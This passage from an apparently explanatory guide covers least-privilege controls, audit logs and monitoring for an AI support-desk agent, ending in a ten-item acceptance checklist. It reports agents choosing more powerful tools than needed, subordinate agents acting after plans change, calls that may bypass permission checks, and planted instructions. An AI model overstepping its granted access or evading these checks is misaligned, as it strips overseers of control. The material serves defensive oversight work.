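Using only a log of tool calls, Shah and Kathrotia detected 16.7% of the faults they had introduced in their tests. At that detection rate, 300 clean runs would support only the claim that violations occur in fewer than about 6% of runs. Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that often leave no trace in tool calls, such as a lost user instruction, so the support desk's detection rate may well be higher. Lena can estimate that rate by planting violations in some runs and counting how many her method finds.

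A supplier's claim of 0% needs the same scrutiny. Unless the supplier gives the number of runs and the rounding rule, 0% might not even mean there were no violations. The wide range in Qu and colleagues' results also suggests that a result applies only to the combination of model and harness tested, so Lena has to restart the count when the shop changes either.

### Permissions nobody uses

Test runs without problems reveal little about permissions the agent never tries to use, and organisations tend to accumulate unused permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which identities on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed.

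To find unused permissions, Lena compares the set granted, G, with the set used over a period, U. The candidates for removal are

G \ U

that is, everything in G that isn't in U. She has to take G from the credentials as well as the role. After 90 days, her list might look like this.

| Unused permission | Decision |
|---|---|
| Adding internal notes to tickets | Remove it, since staff write the notes |
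| Reading payments more than a year old | Remove it from the role, but let staff grant it for one ticket when a warranty claim needs it |
| Sending mail with the gateway's `gmail.compose` token | Keep it, because Gmail has no permission for drafts alone, and recheck that the gateway can't send |

A permission may be unused because nobody has needed it yet. If the need arises at random, once every m days on average, the chance of no use in T days is e^(−T/m). A permission needed about once a year has a 78% chance of going unused for 90 days. Lena therefore asks the support staff before she removes anything, and records an owner and a reason for each unused permission she keeps. When unsure, she can refuse the operation for a month, with an alert to its owner, so a mistake shows up quickly and is easy to reverse.

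An agent's use of a permission doesn't prove that it needs the permission either. Yang and colleagues found that agents often chose a powerful tool when a weaker one was enough, and in a simple comparison, that choice would count as a reason to keep the powerful tool. For operations that can do serious harm, someone should check what the agent used them for.

### How permissions widen again

A design that passes every test can become too permissive without anyone editing the role. This can happen when an outside tool's behaviour changes but its name and arguments stay the same. Zhou and Zhang describe ETDI, a proposal in which suppliers sign each version of a tool's definition, but the signature doesn't reveal a change in behaviour if the definition stays the same. Lena can repeat her trial runs each month with an invented customer whose email address appears nowhere else. If mail from a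 stranger arrives there, the address has leaked.

Permissions and approvals can also outlast the reason for them. Rashidi calls a permission that remains valid after its subtask ends "lingering authority" and describes a system, PORTICO, that withdraws each permission when its subtask is complete. Subordinate agents are easy to overlook because one may keep working after the main agent has changed its plan. On the support desk, Lena can search each night for active grants and approvals that belong to closed tickets, and she should find none.

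People also add standing exceptions to avoid repeated prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or start other programs. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who made a rule made a very broad one. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

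In addition to the exceptions created by allow rules, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, but they are more believable because they reflect badly on its own product. Auto mode ignores the very broad allow rules but doesn't delete them, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. An administrator should remove them from the settings files. Any remaining exception should name one exact command, an owner and an expiry date, and the agent must not be able to edit the script that the command runs.

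### What a log entry must contain

To investigate an action, staff need to know who requested it, what authority it had and what happened. A useful entry contains the following.

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Time, from the harness's clock | Checking that the approval came before the action |
| User, agent and task | Finding who requested the work |
| Operation, arguments and actual target | Establishing what the agent tried to do |
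| Permission or approval ID, with the number of uses | Detecting an approval used twice |
| Decision, policy version, and whether a rule or a model decided | Finding a faulty rule or classifier |
| Outcome: done, refused or unknown | Deciding whether a retry is safe |
| Sources the agent had read | Tracing a request to planted text |
| Fingerprint of the previous entry | Detecting changes to the log |

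Conventional code should write the entry, because the model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. Shah and Kathrotia tested a similar but longer record on 120 runs with faults and 120 without. It caught 98.3% of the faults and raised no false alarms. It also identified the step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs. That share fell to 48.3% without the fields that trace where information came from, and to 65.0% without the fields for approvals and saved states. Shah and Kathrotia introduced the faults themselves, so real incidents may be harder to trace.

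Missing fields can also cause false alarms. In a study of existing agent logs cited by Shah and Kathrotia, a monitor flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Storage is rarely a good reason to leave fields out. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so 400 tickets a day with 20 records each would take about 4 MB a day, plus the full texts that the records point to.

Lena's refusal test covers attempts to change or delete log entries. A buyer should run the same test on a supplier's product, because *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found little reporting of tamper-evident logs in the systems it reviewed.

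### Reading refusal and approval rates

A sudden rise in refusals for one operation may come from planted instructions, a changed tool or a rule that blocks legitimate work. Staff have to read some of the refused calls to tell which. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block by auto mode's classifier, and offers this as evidence that the classifier is useful. However, the rate doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

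A long period without refusals may mean that the agent is staying within its role or that its calls are bypassing the check. Lena schedules one harmless forbidden call each day, and an alarm goes off if the log doesn't record a refusal.

A high approval rate may mean that the agent makes sensible proposals or that reviewers no longer read them. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands in its experiment, so the shop shouldn't assume that the proposals are sensible. It can occasionally add a wrong proposal to Omar's queue, such as a refund for an invented order, and count how many he rejects. The executing service must never carry out these proposals, even if he approves them.

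Refusals and prompts also take up staff time. Surapani and colleagues would judge a least-privilege system by false denials, the burden on users and delay, as well as the attacks it prevents. If staff regularly have to finish work that the agent should have been able to do, they will probably ask for a broad exception.

### Withdrawing a permission

What the shop can still prevent by withdrawing a permission depends on how far the action has progressed.

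| Stage | Effect of withdrawal | What else the shop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet submitted | Every later check refuses the call | Cancel queued actions and approvals, and stop subordinate agents |
| Submitted to a service | A retry fails, but the original request may still succeed | Ask the service to cancel it, or find out whether it ran |
| Delivered | None | Correct or compensate for the effect where possible |

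Omar can stop Clara's refund by withdrawing his approval, but only until the executing service contacts the payment provider. After that, the service treats the refund like any other payment with an unknown outcome.

Withdrawing read permission stops future reads, but the agent may already have copied a record into a draft, its memory or a message to another agent. The shop has to find those copies and delete or restrict them.

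An agent may also have the same permission from more than one source. If Ana withdraws her grant but a colleague's grant covers the same customer, the agent can still read the record. A service that doesn't check for withdrawn tokens may also keep accepting one until it expires. Lena should therefore test revocation by withdrawing access during a trial task and timing how long each service keeps accepting calls.

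### Acceptance checklist

Lena lets the agent start work only if it passes all ten items. She repeats items 2 to 5 whenever the shop changes the model, harness, tools or role.

1. Every operation the agent can reach has an action class, and the system denies new operations until someone classifies them.
2. Using the agent's own credentials, every operation in a forbidden cell ends in a refusal, an unchanged target and a log entry, by every route.
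3. The permitted calls work in the same test.
4. The system refuses permitted operations with the wrong customer, order, recipient or amount.
5. Runs on different, realistic tickets put the 95% upper bound on oversteps below a rate that the shop chose beforehand.
6. The agent used every permission during the review period, or the permission has a named owner and a written reason.
7. No standing rule allows arbitrary commands, and every exception has an expiry date.
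8. An approval fails if someone changes the action, the approval expires, the service has already used it, or the target record has changed.
9. A person who wasn't involved can reconstruct a randomly chosen action from the log, and the agent can't alter that log.
10. After a trial withdrawal, every service refuses new calls within the time the shop has set, and staff can list all requests with an unknown outcome.
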